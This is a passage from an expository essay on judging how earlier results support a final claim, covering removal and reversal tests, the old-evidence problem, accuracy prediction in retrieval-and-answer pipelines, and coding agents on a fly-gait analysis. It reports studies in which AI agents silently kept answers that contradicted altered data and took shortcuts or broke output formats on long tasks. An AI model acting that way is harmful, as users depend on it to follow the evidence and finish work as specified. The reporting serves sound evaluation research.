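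In the replacement case, a developer's benchmark has no known connection to the office's memos and leaves the probability at 0.50. A large sample of finished memos raises the probability to 0.95 with or without the benchmark.

| Relation | Both results | Without the earlier | Without the later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Convergence | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Replacement | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

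Removing the earlier result lowers the probability of the claim by 0.35 in the composition, by 0.12 in the convergence and not at all in the replacement. Composition and convergence differ mainly in the probability that remains. An office that requires a probability of 0.80 could lose either of the convergent results and still make its claim, but it could not lose either link of the chain. The two links also raise the probability more together than their separate effects suggest. Two independent results that each raised it from 0.50 to 0.55 would together raise it to only 0.60.

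Informal logicians have used similar tests on arguments. *The TRUE Test of Linkage* (Vorobej, 1994) proposes a test of "type reduction upon elimination" to identify linked arguments, whose premises work together, so that criticizing a single premise is especially damaging. It isn't always clear whether premises are linked. *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure* (Yu, 2025) discusses a man whose swimming suit is wet and whose hair is plastered down. One could read these facts as separate or joint reasons to think he has been swimming. A shower would explain the hair and a washing machine the suit, but few things other than a swim explain both. The probabilities could therefore resemble the composition row even though neither fact is an input to the other, so an evaluator has to look at how the studies connect to establish composition.

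### Reversing the earlier result

A vendor might report that a high benchmark score shows a system is ready for legal work. If the score had been low, the vendor would have written that benchmark questions are unlike real legal work and that the office's own trial is what counts. The conclusion would have been the same either way, so the score does not support it. A reader who used only the removal test might miss this, because the report could seem weaker without the score. The reversal test exposes the problem because the evaluator asks whether the claim would have less support if the score had been low.

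The two tests are connected by an identity:

$$P(F \mid E_1 \wedge E_2) - P(F \mid E_2) = P(\neg E_1 \mid E_2) \times [P(F \mid E_1 \wedge E_2) - P(F \mid \neg E_1 \wedge E_2)]$$

The left side is the loss from removing the earlier result. The right side is the loss from reversing it, multiplied by the probability, given only the later result, that the earlier one would have come out the other way. The identity holds because $P(F \mid E_2)$ is a weighted average of the probabilities of $F$ under the two possible earlier results. If reversing the earlier result would make no difference, removing it can't make one either, so a reader who thinks otherwise is being inconsistent.

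In the composition row, suppose that an office with only the review study gives a favorable draft result a probability of 0.5. An unfavorable draft result would then lower the claim's probability from 0.90 to 0.20. This drop of 0.70 is twice the 0.35 drop from removing the draft result. In the convergence row, if an unfavorable spot check would count against the claim as strongly as a favorable one counts for it, reversing the spot check leaves the claim with odds of 5 to 4, or a probability of 0.56. In the replacement row, the claim's probability stays at 0.95.

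Removing a result and reversing it can change a claim's probability by very different amounts when the result was highly likely in advance. If 95% of comparable systems pass a basic safety check, and a failure would lower the claim's probability by 0.60 compared with a pass, then removing a pass lowers that probability by only 0.03. An evaluator who looked only at removal might drop the check as useless, although a failure could have stopped the deployment.

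A score can change in many ways, so the evaluator has to say which alternative counts as the reverse. A slightly lower score might not affect the claim, while a very low one would defeat it. Reynolds asks for something similar in another audit question, about what observation would defeat the composed claim.

### Changing the evidence given to AI scientists

Both tests so far rely on an evaluator's judgment about what would have happened, but researchers can sometimes change the evidence and see what happens. Zhang and Li (2026) did this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* with AI agents that analyze biological data. They gave each agent a question with different versions of the data files. A null version shuffled the cells and genes and renamed identifiers, which left the evidence intact. A withdrawal version removed the evidence for the correct answer, for example by deleting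 a gene, and a flip version altered the data to support a different answer. For every version, they recomputed a statistic chosen in advance, so they knew which answer, if any, the data supported.

One multiple-choice question was about which gene marks endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in a human tendon dataset. The right answer was PECAM1. In the withdrawal version, PECAM1 was missing from the data. An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 noticed this but chose PECAM1 anyway as "the only option left". The flip version swapped the values of PECAM1 and another gene, PAX7, so the data supported PAX7.

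Different agents made 16 sets of runs on this question, and all of them answered PECAM1 on the original data. In 3 sets, the agent reported that the data were insufficient after the withdrawal, then switched to PAX7 after the flip. In 11, the agent kept PECAM1 throughout. In the other 2, the agent kept PECAM1 after the withdrawal without reporting that the data were insufficient, but switched after the flip. If only the withdrawal had been tested, the answers in these 2 sets would have looked independent of the data. An agent can still reach PECAM1 by elimination after it is deleted, because the evidence against the other genes remains.

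Across 18 questions of this type, the agents running Claude models were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate without it. Only 41% of their runs gave the correct answer, changed it or reported insufficient data when the data was withdrawn, and followed the data when it was flipped. Null versions changed answers no more often than rerunning the agent did, which rules out ordinary variation between runs as the explanation. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless labels in the ten questions about particular genes, the share of runs that followed the flipped data rose from 58% to 93%. This suggests that the agents could analyze the data but often let prior knowledge override it.

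The 18 questions came from a benchmark of 193, most of which could not be decided by a single statistic. The multiple-choice format also pushed agents to pick an answer after a result was withdrawn. A careful scientist might also distrust data that contradict familiar biology. Still, in most of the runs where agents kept their original answer after a result was reversed, they did not mention any conflict.

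Zhang and Li also prove that no one can tell from a single run whether an answer depended on the data, because two agents could produce identical runs but respond differently if the data changed. Similarly, a reader who sees only the finished evaluation report can't tell whether its writer would have reached a different conclusion without the benchmark.

But the experiment measures reliance rather than support. The original data supported PECAM1 in all 16 cases, including those where the agent would have given that answer regardless. Feeding correct inputs to one stage of a running pipeline is also different, because it intervenes on the system rather than the evidence.

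### Redundancy, reliance and selection

Suppose the office has two independent samples of finished memos, either of which would raise the probability of its claim from 0.50 to 0.95. Together they raise it to 0.997, so removing either one lowers it by less than 0.05. An evaluator who removes results one at a time could conclude that neither matters, although removing both would return the probability to 0.50. ICAR's *Linked Argumentation*, an encyclopedia entry on argument structure, reports a related point by the philosopher Douglas Walton that a critic has to test each convergent argument separately, while the person arguing can concede one without giving up the conclusion.

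The evaluator should therefore remove results in groups as well as one at a time. Bayes factors also help, because each sample still multiplies the odds by 19 even when the probability is already close to 1. If the second sample were only the same memos scored again, though, it would add little to either the odds or the probability.

A sound chain of results can also stop adding support for a claim once later evidence is available. Suppose the draft and review studies fit together and raise the claim's probability to 0.90, and the office then checks a large sample of finished memos, which raises it to 0.95. The draft study may now add nothing, since the sample directly shows how many memos are defective and the remaining doubt is about whether next year's requests will be similar. (The sample "screens off" the draft study from the claim.) This doesn't mean the chain was faulty, and the two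 earlier studies could matter again if the office later found that its sample had left out urgent requests.

The more direct evidence there is, the more completely it replaces an earlier result. If the office checks 200 memos and finds no defects, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the defect rate is about 1.5%. If it checks only 20 and finds none, the bound is about 14%, and a relevant draft study could still make a large difference to the claim.

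The opposite problem arises when an evaluator relies on a result that gives no support. A manager might approve a system for drafting legal memos because it scored well on a test of general reasoning, although nobody has shown that scores on that test are related to the quality of legal memos. Removing the score would change the manager's decision but not the evidence that the system drafts memos well. Asking the manager for probabilities doesn't reveal the mistake, because someone who wrongly believes the score is relevant could report 0.90 with it and 0.55 without it, the same numbers as when the score does support the claim. An evaluator has to justify both probabilities from the studies before comparing them.

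An earlier result may also matter only because it led to the later study. Suppose the office uses a benchmark to pick 3 of 20 systems for a trial, then checks finished memos from each. Without the benchmark, it might never have tried the system it bought, and there would be no evidence about that system's memos. Taken literally, Reynolds's question about a world without the earlier study would make the benchmark indispensable. The formula, however, holds the trial result fixed, and if the trial is large, the benchmark adds nothing to it, so this is a case of replacement. Reynolds allows that a benchmark can be useful for choosing systems, but says that it gains no wider validity when the chosen system does well. The office needs to estimate the defect rate from different memos than the ones it used to choose a winner, because the best performer in any one sample probably had some luck.

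### Imagining away a result one already knows

To apply the removal test, an evaluator needs the probability of the final claim without the earlier result. But the evaluator usually knows that result already, and current confidence in the claim reflects it. Philosophers call the general difficulty the problem of old evidence. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, raised it against the Bayesian view that evidence $e$ confirms a theory $T$ when $P(T \mid e)$ is greater than $P(T)$. Once scientists are certain of $e$, both $P(e)$ and $P(e \mid T)$ equal one, so

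$$P(T \mid e) = \frac{P(T) \times P(e \mid T)}{P(e)} = P(T)$$

A fact that is already known can still confirm a new theory. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had established more than half a century earlier, and other physicists found the argument very persuasive. The identity for removal and reversal has trouble accounting for support from known results. An evaluator who is certain of $E_1$ gives $\neg E_1$ a probability of zero, so the calculated loss from removal is zero no matter how much the result mattered.

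A natural reply is to use a counterfactual degree of belief, the one the scientist would have without knowing $e$. *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (Sprenger, 2014) describes Colin Howson's version, in which one removes $e$ from the scientist's background knowledge and works out how far the odds on the theory would move if the scientist learned $e$ now. Glymour accepts that this works for a coin. If three flips give two heads and a tail, the relevant probability of that outcome is the one it had before the flips.

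He doubts that this approach works for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, because no single event made the anomaly certain. Leverrier calculated it in the mid-nineteenth century, and Newcomb obtained a substantially higher value around 1890. Both used an approximation that could have mistakenly produced the whole effect, and Doolittle did not confirm Newcomb's value by another method until 1912. Confidence in the anomaly may have risen and fallen several times, so there is no obvious earlier degree of belief to go back to.

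Other beliefs also come to depend on a known result. Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, points out that scientists may have run later experiments only because of the old result. Removing everything that depends on it would require either returning to the beliefs of 1859, which were nothing like Einstein's in 1915, or inventing a history of science in which nobody had noticed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

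The reversal test has the same difficulty. Sprenger discusses David Christensen's proposal to measure support as $P(T \mid e) - P(T \mid \neg e)$, which compares the theory's probability given $e$ with its probability given that $e$ is false. This works better than the usual measure when $e$ is almost certain. When $e$ is completely certain, $P(T \mid \neg e)$ involves a division by zero, and one again has to imagine not knowing $e$.

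Another family of solutions, which began with Daniel Garber, holds that the theory is confirmed by the discovery that it implies the old evidence. Similarly, an office may have known a benchmark score for a year before reading a study showing that the benchmark predicts draft defects. Its confidence rises because it has learned of the connection, even though it already knew the score. Howson rejects this approach in *Putting on the Garber Style?* and maintains that an ordinary Bayesian solution exists. According to Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, none of the many proposals is definitive.

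Evaluators are often in a situation closer to the coin example than to the Mercury example, because they usually know when a benchmark result will arrive and can prepare for it. Reynolds recommends registering, before anyone opens the confirmatory results, which results would support the claim, defeat it or leave it unresolved. An office could also record the probability it would assign to the claim under each combination of results. If everyone in the office already knows the benchmark score, the office could show both studies to one group of outside assessors and only the later study to another, then compare their estimates.

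Neither method helps much if the earlier result has shaped the later study. For example, the developer may have changed the model after reading its benchmark errors, or the office may have based its review instructions on them. The evaluator then can't say what the later study would have found without the benchmark. They can still ask whether the benchmark score changes the probability of the claim, given the current system and the later result.

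### A wrong forecast that passes both tests

Even when the probabilities are available and the earlier result passes both tests, the conclusion can still be wrong. The office bought system H because H produced fewer defective drafts than L, but it ended up with more defective memos. Without the draft study, the office would have had no reason to prefer H, and if the draft results had been reversed, it would have bought L. By the office's own probabilities, the draft study made a large marginal contribution, and the office was right that its conclusion depended on that study. But it had calculated those probabilities by assuming that reviewers catch the same share of each system's defects, and removing or reversing the draft result leaves that assumption in place. To find the mistake, the office would have to examine the assumption that connects the draft result to the conclusion about memos.

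## Stage accuracies in retrieval-and-answer systems

Engineers who build a system from several models can often check such an assumption directly, because they can record what each stage passes to the next. In retrieval-augmented generation, a common design, a retriever searches a collection of documents for passages that match a question. A reranker, usually a slower and more accurate model, scores those passages again and keeps the best few. A language model, called the generator, then reads them and writes the answer.

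Every stage comes in several versions, which can be combined in many ways. *Atlas* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) describes a workflow with three retrieval depths, two rerankers, two reranking depths and six generators, which makes 72 configurations. Adding a router that sends easy questions to a small generator and hard ones to a large one brings the number to 288. If a second model also criticizes each answer and the generator revises it, there are 1,728. Running all of them on a few hundred questions each would cost too much, so engineers try to predict the accuracy of the whole system from tests of its parts.

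### Why times add up but accuracies don't multiply

The usual shortcut is to multiply the accuracies of the separate stages. *IPA* (Ghafouri, Razavi and colleagues, 2023) uses this product to choose models for pipelines such as video monitoring, where a detector finds objects in a frame and a classifier identifies them. A light detector that scores 45.7% and a light classifier that scores 69.75% have a product of 31.9%. A heavier pair, at 64.1% and 76.13%, has a product of 48.8%.

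Ghafouri and colleagues call the product a heuristic for ranking pipelines and acknowledge that correlated errors could undermine it. They argue that nobody can build a labeled test set for every combination of models, and that the field has no better measure yet. That is reasonable if someone later checks the ranking. But their reported accuracy gain of up to 21% is a gain in this product, so it doesn't show that the finished outputs improved.

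Engineers can predict latency, the time a system takes to respond, much more safely than accuracy. If stages run one after another, the total time is by definition the sum of their times. In an example from Gravara and colleagues, a retriever takes 12 milliseconds, a reranker 38 and a generator 385, for a total of 435. The average total equals the sum of the stage averages even if slow retrievals tend to come with slow answers. The sum is basically right but needs some corrections, because requests may wait in a queue between stages, and adding up the times for each stage's slowest 1% of requests does not give the time for the slowest 1% overall.

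Accuracy has no such rule. Let $R$, $K$ and $G$ mean that retrieval, reranking and generation succeed. The probability that all three succeed is

$$P(R \wedge K \wedge G) = P(R) \times P(K \mid R) \times P(G \mid R \wedge K)$$

The shortcut replaces the last two factors with accuracies from separate benchmarks, where the reranker and generator had different inputs. It also leaves out correct answers that follow an earlier failure. Some stage scores aren't probabilities. For example, the detector's 45.7% is a mean average precision, which summarizes how well the detector finds and labels objects at many settings. Multiplying it by a classifier's accuracy doesn't give the probability of any event.

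To test the shortcut, Gravara and colleagues measured working versions of their three workflows, with 96, 128 and 216 configurations. All of them answered questions from SQuAD, a set of reading questions about Wikipedia passages, and were scored by F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank correlation between the product and measured accuracy, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.295 for the basic workflow, 0.186 with a router and 0.068 with both a router and a revision loop. In all three workflows, none of the five configurations with the highest products was among the five that scored highest. The configuration with the highest product scored 0.322, 0.720 and 0.657 below the best one, which means it scored at most 0.28 in the second workflow.

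One of the bad choices was a reranker. The product ranked bge-base above ms-marco because bge-base scored higher on its own benchmark, but in the workflow with a router and a revision loop, bge-base worked less well with the later stages. Depending on the budget, the plans the product selected were 0.22 to 0.35 less accurate than those chosen with the method that Gravara and colleagues propose.

### Sorting outputs into quality levels

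Their method tracks the quality of each intermediate output. They run the stages on 200 calibration questions and score every intermediate output, for example by whether the passages still contain the evidence the generator needs. They then sort the scores into four levels, with the same boundaries for every version of a stage, so a given level means the same thing for every retriever.

Next they record how often each retriever's output falls into each level. For every pair of neighboring stages, they estimate how often an input at one level leads to an output at another. Finally they chain these rates together and weight each level of the final answer by the average accuracy of the calibration answers at that level. For a retriever $r$, a reranker $k$ and a generator $g$, the predicted accuracy is

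$$\hat{A} = \sum_{a,b,c} P_r(a) \times P_{r,k}(b \mid a) \times P_{k,g}(c \mid b) \times m(c)$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the levels of the retrieved passages, the reranked passages and the answer, and $m(c)$ is the average accuracy at level $c$. For a router, the method also includes the probability that a question takes each branch. For a revision loop, it applies the same table of rates once per round.

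A constructed example with two levels of passages shows what the product misses. Suppose the retriever finds good passages for 70% of questions. Generator 1 answers correctly 90% of the time with good passages and 30% with poor ones. For generator 2, the rates are 85% and 60%. An engineer who tests both generators on good passages and multiplies gets $0.70 \times 0.90 = 0.63$ for generator 1 and $0.70 \times 0.85 = 0.595$ for generator 2, and picks generator 1. The chained estimate also counts the questions with poor passages:

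$$\begin{aligned} \text{Generator 1:} \quad & 0.70 \times 0.90 + 0.30 \times 0.30 = 0.72 \\ \text{Generator 2:} \quad & 0.70 \times 0.85 + 0.30 \times 0.60 = 0.775 \end{aligned}$$

Generator 2 is the better choice. It is 5 points worse than generator 1 on good passages but 30 points better on poor ones. The two would tie if the retriever found good passages for six in seven questions, or about 86%. If the retriever improved beyond that, generator 1 would become the better choice.

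Real generators also do fairly well with poor passages. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that leading models at the time answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the passages did not contain enough information to settle them. Many correct answers remained even after the researchers excluded questions that the models could answer without passages. This is partly because an incomplete passage can still supply a useful clue, so an evaluator may need to grade passages on more than two levels.

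Gravara and colleagues compared their predictor with the simple product and with an adjusted product. The adjusted product still uses one number per stage, but those numbers come from the same calibration data as the predictor. They also included a fourth workflow, which has a revision loop and no router.

| Workflow | Configurations | Rank correlation, product | Rank correlation, adjusted product | Rank correlation, chained levels |
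|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96 | 0.295 | 0.555 | 0.947 |
| Router | 128 | 0.186 | 0.425 | 0.921 |
| Revision loop | 60 | -0.372 | 0.619 | 0.783 |
| Router and revision loop | 216 | 0.068 | 0.294 | 0.882 |

The adjusted product separates two problems. The first is an endpoint mismatch, because standalone benchmarks test a stage on the wrong inputs. Measuring the stages on the workflow's own data corrects much of this. The second is that a single average per stage can't show how a generator responds to better or worse passages. The levels supply that information, and in three of the four workflows they increase the correlation more than the first correction did.

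The predictor's first choice was the best configuration in the basic workflow, but scored 0.046 below the best with the router and 0.094 below it with the router and loop. With the revision loop alone, it scored 0.127 below the best, while the product picked the best of the 60 configurations despite ranking them roughly backward. Rank correlation covers the whole list, but an engineer deploys only the top entry, which a bad ranking can get right by luck. The smaller losses may also be noise, because each score is an average over 100 test questions and can have a standard error of up to 0.05. The generators had only 1 to 12 billion parameters, and all four workflows used the same dataset, so the results amount to one favorable test rather than four independent ones.

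The method needs much less testing than running every configuration. The basic workflow has 23 sets of rates to estimate. With 5 calibration questions for each set (115 measurements), the predictor ranked configurations better than the adjusted product did, and with 1,840 measurements its correlation reached 0.93. Gravara and colleagues report a 2.6-fold reduction, but their counts suggest about tenfold, since running 96 configurations on 200 questions takes 19,200 runs, compared with 1,840 measurements. The two figures may measure testing effort in different units. In a simulation with 32 versions of each stage, the reduction exceeded 80-fold. With four or fewer versions per stage, running every configuration can take less work.

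### What a quality level has to preserve

The chained estimate is correct only if an output's level captures everything about the output that affects later stages. For example, once the level of the reranked passages is known, the retriever must have no further effect on the answer. The requirement is slightly weaker for adjacent stages because Gravara and colleagues estimate separate rates for each pair of versions. The estimate can therefore allow for two rerankers whose passages are at the same level but suit a generator differently. The formula does not account for effects from earlier, non-adjacent stages, or for a property of the question, such as its difficulty, that affects retrieval and generation separately.

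Suppose the engineer in the constructed example switches to another retriever that also finds good passages 70% of the time, but whose poor passages are misleading rather than just irrelevant. Generator 2 might then be right on only 20% of the questions with poor passages, while generator 1 stays at 30%. Generator 2's overall accuracy would fall to 0.655, making generator 1, still at 0.72, the better choice. The levels would stay the same because "poor" covers both irrelevant and misleading passages. The engineer would discover the problem by measuring the generators again with the new retriever. But if there were a reranker between the retriever and the generator, they would no longer be neighboring stages, and the method would not require that measurement.

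The assumption fails in practice in the revision loop. The predictor applies the same rates in every round, so its forecasts depend less and less on the quality of the initial passages. After one round, predictions for systems that differed only in their earlier stages varied by 0.29. After three or more rounds, they varied by at most 0.03, while the measured accuracies still varied by up to 0.36. This is probably because a poor answer may come from a slip, which revision can fix, or from missing evidence, which it usually can't, and the level doesn't distinguish the two. Gravara and colleagues suggest making the rates depend on the quality of the answer that entered the loop, which would require more measurements.

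How useful a quality level is also depends on where in the system the engineer measures it. In *Recall Is Not Enough*, Bala (2026) studied systems that can fit only a small part of the retrieved text, 160 tokens or roughly 120 words, into the generator's prompt. Recall, the standard retrieval score, measures how many of the needed documents the retriever found. Among cases with perfect recall, Bala's check found the answer missing from the prompt in 27%, although in a minority of these the prompt contained a paraphrase that the check missed. The generator matched the reference answer exactly in 50% of cases when the check found the answer in the prompt and in 11% when it did not. An engineer who used recall as the quality level would assign both groups the top level.

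Bala also changed the step that selects the text. On one dataset, the new version included more of the needed documents, but the answer was no more likely to survive and accuracy did not improve. This is better evidence than a correlation that accuracy depends on whether the answer survives, at least for short factual questions. Some retrieval scores can still be useful. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) reports that scores that count the individual facts in the retrieved passages reliably predict the quality of the final output when retrieval and generation have the same aim, but that complex or iterative pipelines can weaken the link.

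### Running the stages in every combination

Both the product and the chained estimate predict the accuracy of configurations that nobody has run. In a factorial experiment, researchers choose a few versions of each stage and run every combination, so they can measure whether the effect of one stage depends on another. Let $Y_{ij}$ be the average score with retrieval method $i$ and generator $j$, where 0 is the weaker version and 1 the stronger. The interaction is

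$$I = (Y_{11} - Y_{01}) - (Y_{10} - Y_{00})$$

The interaction between retrieval and generation is the gain from better retrieval with the strong generator, minus the gain with the weak one. If it is zero, an engineer can test each improvement separately and add up the gains.

In *CAFE*, Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026) built software for such experiments and tried it on 50 HotpotQA questions, each requiring facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They ran all 18 combinations of three retrieval methods, three generators and a final step that was either on or off. A separate model graded the answers from 0 to 2. Without retrieval, the smallest generator averaged 0.36 and the largest 1.13. With retrieval and reranking, they averaged 1.59 and 1.78.

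Retrieval therefore added 1.23 points for the small generator and 0.65 for the large one, an interaction of -0.58. Testing one improvement at a time on the weakest system would show gains of 1.23 from retrieval and 0.77 from the larger generator. Adding both to the starting score of 0.36 gives a forecast of 2.36, which is above the scale's maximum of 2. Multiplying would give an even worse forecast because it assumes that retrieval multiplies every generator's score by the same factor, and here the factors were 4.4 for the small generator and 1.6 for the large one. Even a small model can often find the answer in retrieved evidence, but without retrieval it has to rely on what it learned in training.

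Part of this interaction may be a ceiling effect, because the large generator had less room to improve. Lukassen and colleagues also fitted a model that treats the grades as ordered categories, which reduces that problem. In that model, the large generator's advantage over the small one was still clearly larger without retrieval, but there was no sign that it differed between plain retrieval and reranking.

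They ran each configuration only once per question, although their software recommends repeated runs and warned that the significance tests in this study were unstable. However, the final step was a placebo that returned the answer unchanged, so they had in effect accidentally run each pairing of retrieval method and generator twice. The two averages differed by at most 0.08, far less than the interaction.

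Interactions are not always this large. Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, tested all 16 combinations of four optional features on 24 questions with two generators. Of eleven interactions, only one had a confidence interval that excluded zero, which Chong says is about what chance would produce. That interaction was between a check for missing parts of the answer and a search guided by tables of contents, which seem to fill some of the same gaps. The check raised quality by 0.51 points on a five-point scale without the guided search and by 0.27 with it. For the other features, adding up the separate gains would have estimated the combined gain fairly well.

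*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) reports that, in the same set of systems, separately measured gains overpredicted the combined improvement in document ranking but not in faithfulness, which is whether the retrieved passages support the answer. The three best changes to retrieval, measured one at a time, predicted a 47% improvement in a document-ranking score. A pipeline with all three improved by 17%, but it also contained other changes, so overlap among the three may not explain the whole shortfall. For faithfulness, the separate gains predicted a 28% improvement and the best pipeline achieved 32%. Levy and colleagues had said in advance that they would look for interactions explaining at least 20% of the variation in faithfulness, and they found none that large.

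Retrieval quality and faithfulness were almost uncorrelated (-0.01) in the same study. A generator can be faithful to the wrong passages, so neither score can substitute for a measure of accuracy. The best configuration also depended on the size of the collection. One configuration retrieved best from 5,000 and 15,000 documents, but another overtook it at 25,000 and scored 13.7% higher at 200,000. Rates measured on a small collection may therefore be wrong for a large one, even if every model stays the same.

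### Which stage measurements the conclusion needs

The removal test can show which of these measurements support a choice. In the constructed example with the original retriever, the claim that generator 2 will do better depends on all of them. Without the accuracies on poor passages, generator 1 could be right from 63% to 93% of the time and generator 2 from 59.5% to 89.5%, so the engineer couldn't choose. Without the retrieval rate, the engineer wouldn't know whether it was above or below 86%. If the retriever had found good passages for 95% of questions, generator 1 would have done better, with 87% of its answers right against about 84% for generator 2.

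Standalone benchmark scores do much worse on this test. The correlation was 0.068 in the most complex workflow, so learning the scores would hardly change the probability that a given configuration was one of the better ones. An engineer who trusted the product of the scores would expect a bigger change, so the probabilities for the test have to come from complete runs of at least some configurations.

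When engineers run a configuration from end to end on enough questions, the direct result replaces the chained estimate. The chained estimate is most useful for the other configurations. In the basic workflow, four of the predictor's top five configurations were among the five best, so an engineer could have run only the predictor's top five from end to end and chosen the most accurate one. Its own end-to-end runs, preferably on fresh questions, would then support the claim about its accuracy, but the claim that it beats the other 91 configurations would still depend on the stage measurements.

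The stage accuracies become relevant to the winner's accuracy again when a part changes. A new generator outdates the complete run, but the rates for the retriever and reranker still hold. The engineer can measure the new generator with the existing reranker and recalculate the overall accuracy, provided that the quality level still captures what the new generator needs from a passage.

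## Coding agents on a seven-stage neuroscience analysis

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs with little supervision. Unlike a reranker, which is the same model whether it is tested alone or inside a pipeline, an agent has to write each stage of an analysis from scratch, and it may write a stage worse when it has six others to write as well. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave agents the parts of a real analysis one at a time, then the whole analysis at once.

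The team, from Cornell University and the Janelia Research Campus, used an analysis of how particular neurons affect the way fruit flies walk. It covers 44 videos, four for each of ten genetic lines of flies and four for a control group. Each video shows about ten flies in a circular arena while a light that alters the activity of those neurons goes on and off ten times.

Body tracking finds every fly in every frame and keeps track of which is which. Registration converts their positions from pixels to millimeters and repairs gaps. Keypoint tracking locates 21 points on each fly's body, including the tips of its legs. Feature computation turns the flies' paths into 16 measures of movement, and a classifier uses these to detect when a fly is walking. Gait segmentation labels each leg of a walking fly as on the ground (stance) or in the air (swing). Finally, a statistical comparison tests,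 for each fly line, whether the light changes how long the legs stay on the ground compared with the control group.

### Passing by a scientist's standard

The pass marks come from solutions that scientists already use. An agent's body tracker had to do at least as well as the scientists' tracker, its keypoint model could have up to 1.5 times the error of theirs, and its walking classifier needed at least 95% of their classifier's accuracy. For registration and features, the agent's output had to be within a small tolerance of the scientists' output. The final comparison had the strictest rule, because the agent had to get all 60 yes-or-no findings right, one for each combination of ten lines, two walking speeds and three significance thresholds, with some leeway for borderline p-values.

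Four agents attempted each stage three times. They were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, each run in its maker's coding tool (Claude Code or Codex) and in a third tool, Terminus-2. Only the Claude Code and Codex agents attempted the whole analysis, also three times each, with a prompt that contained the instructions for every stage. Both companies have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so these pass rates don't show the limit of what agents can do now.

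| Stage | Passes alone, all four agents | Passes alone, Claude Code and Codex | Passes in the whole analysis, Claude Code and Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Registration | 8 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Keypoint tracking | 9 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Feature computation | 10 of 12 | 6 of 6 | no score |
| Walking classification | 11 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
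| Gait segmentation | 2 of 12 | 0 of 6 | no score |
| Statistical comparison | 8 of 12 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

No agent passed body tracking, and only Opus in Terminus-2 passed gait segmentation. Both Opus agents solved the final comparison in every trial when it was a separate task, and the two GPT-5.4 agents each solved it in one of three trials. No agent solved it as part of the whole analysis. Six more trials used a short prompt that gave the goal but not the stages, and none passed.

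The partial scores overstate how well the agents did. In the whole analysis, Claude Code got 47% of the lines right and Codex 30%. Across all twelve runs with either prompt, the agents found only 1 of 48 lines with a significant effect. This implies that four of the ten lines in each run had one, so a program that reported no effect for every line would have scored 60%. Broken stages can easily produce a correct answer when the correct answer is "no effect". *From Logs to Faults* (2026) describes a similar problem in retrieval pipelines, which sometimes answer correctly despite a fault in an intermediate stage that could cause failures on other questions.

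Agents did best where they could measure their own progress. The keypoint instructions gave an error formula and a target, and in all 11 trials where an agent made more than one version, the last was better than the first. The body tracking instructions also gave an error formula, but the agents had no correct positions to compare their results with, so they had to judge them by eye or invent a measure. In 4 of 8 such trials, they submitted a tracker worse than their first attempt. An early version of the keypoint instructions gave no error formula or target, and the agents' models were poor until the researchers added both.

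Some passes depend on where the researchers set the tolerance. They report that 92% of trials keep the same result if the tolerance doubles, but most of the exceptions are in gait segmentation, which goes from 2 passes in 12 to 8. Halving the tolerance takes feature computation from 10 passes to none. Whether these agents are close to solving gait segmentation therefore depends on how much error the final comparison can tolerate, which the researchers decided by consulting scientists.

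### Stages that got worse without inheriting errors

Horstmann and colleagues scored registration, keypoint tracking and walking classification independently of what the agent's earlier stages produced, for example on test images that the agent had never seen. The agents still passed these stages less often than when they worked on them alone. Without independent scoring, one would expect bad body tracking to ruin everything after it. Multiplying the stages' pass rates would also have predicted failure, since two of them are zero for these agents.

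Keypoint tracking is the clearest case, because passes fell from 6 of 6 to 1 of 6 even though the training images, target and test were the same in both settings. The other two stages are weaker evidence. Claude Code no longer passed registration in the whole analysis, but its average score hardly changed, from 1.93 alone to 1.92, on a scale where 1 is the pass mark. The classifier's fall from 5 passes to 3 could be chance. The classifier may also have inherited some errors after all, because the agent had to compute the training features with its own code in the whole analysis, whereas the researchers supplied them when it worked on the classifier alone.

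Much of the decline came from careless file formatting. When agents did the whole analysis, nearly half of the keypoint and classifier files broke the format specified in the prompt, so the researchers could not run them. This did not happen when the agent had only one model to submit. Codex's three classifier scores have a mean of 1.123 and a standard deviation of 1.946. Since no score can be negative, the standard deviation can be that large only if two of the scores are zero, which leaves about 3.4 for the third. That classifier was excellent, scoring nearly three times Codex's average when it worked on the classifier alone. The other two presumably scored zero because the researchers could not run them.

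The agents also took shortcuts. Claude Code trained its keypoint models for less time, and Codex left out the data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) that it had used every time it worked on keypoints alone. Both had time to spare, since the limit was 24 hours and Claude Code took 5 on average and Codex 1. Claude Code wrote about 89,000 tokens for the whole analysis, compared with about 197,000 when it did the seven stages separately. Codex wrote 70,000 and 184,000. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the agents lose attention over long tasks. These figures fit that explanation, but the study did not test it against others.

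In terms of the five fields, this is an endpoint mismatch in the conditions. It is easy to overlook because the agent, the test data and the scoring stayed the same. A single-stage pass supports a claim about an agent that has one stage to build, but in the whole analysis the agent has to build all of them. A laboratory could restore the original conditions by giving each stage to a fresh session of the agent, which the study did not try. The single-stage results would then be relevant again, and the main remaining risk would be errors that pass from one stage to the next.

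### Replacing intermediate data with correct data

To find out how much damage such errors did, Horstmann and colleagues took the programs the agents had written for the whole analysis, replaced some of the intermediate data with correct data, and reran the remaining stages.

| Data that the final comparison used | Lines right, Claude Code | Lines right, Codex | Passes |
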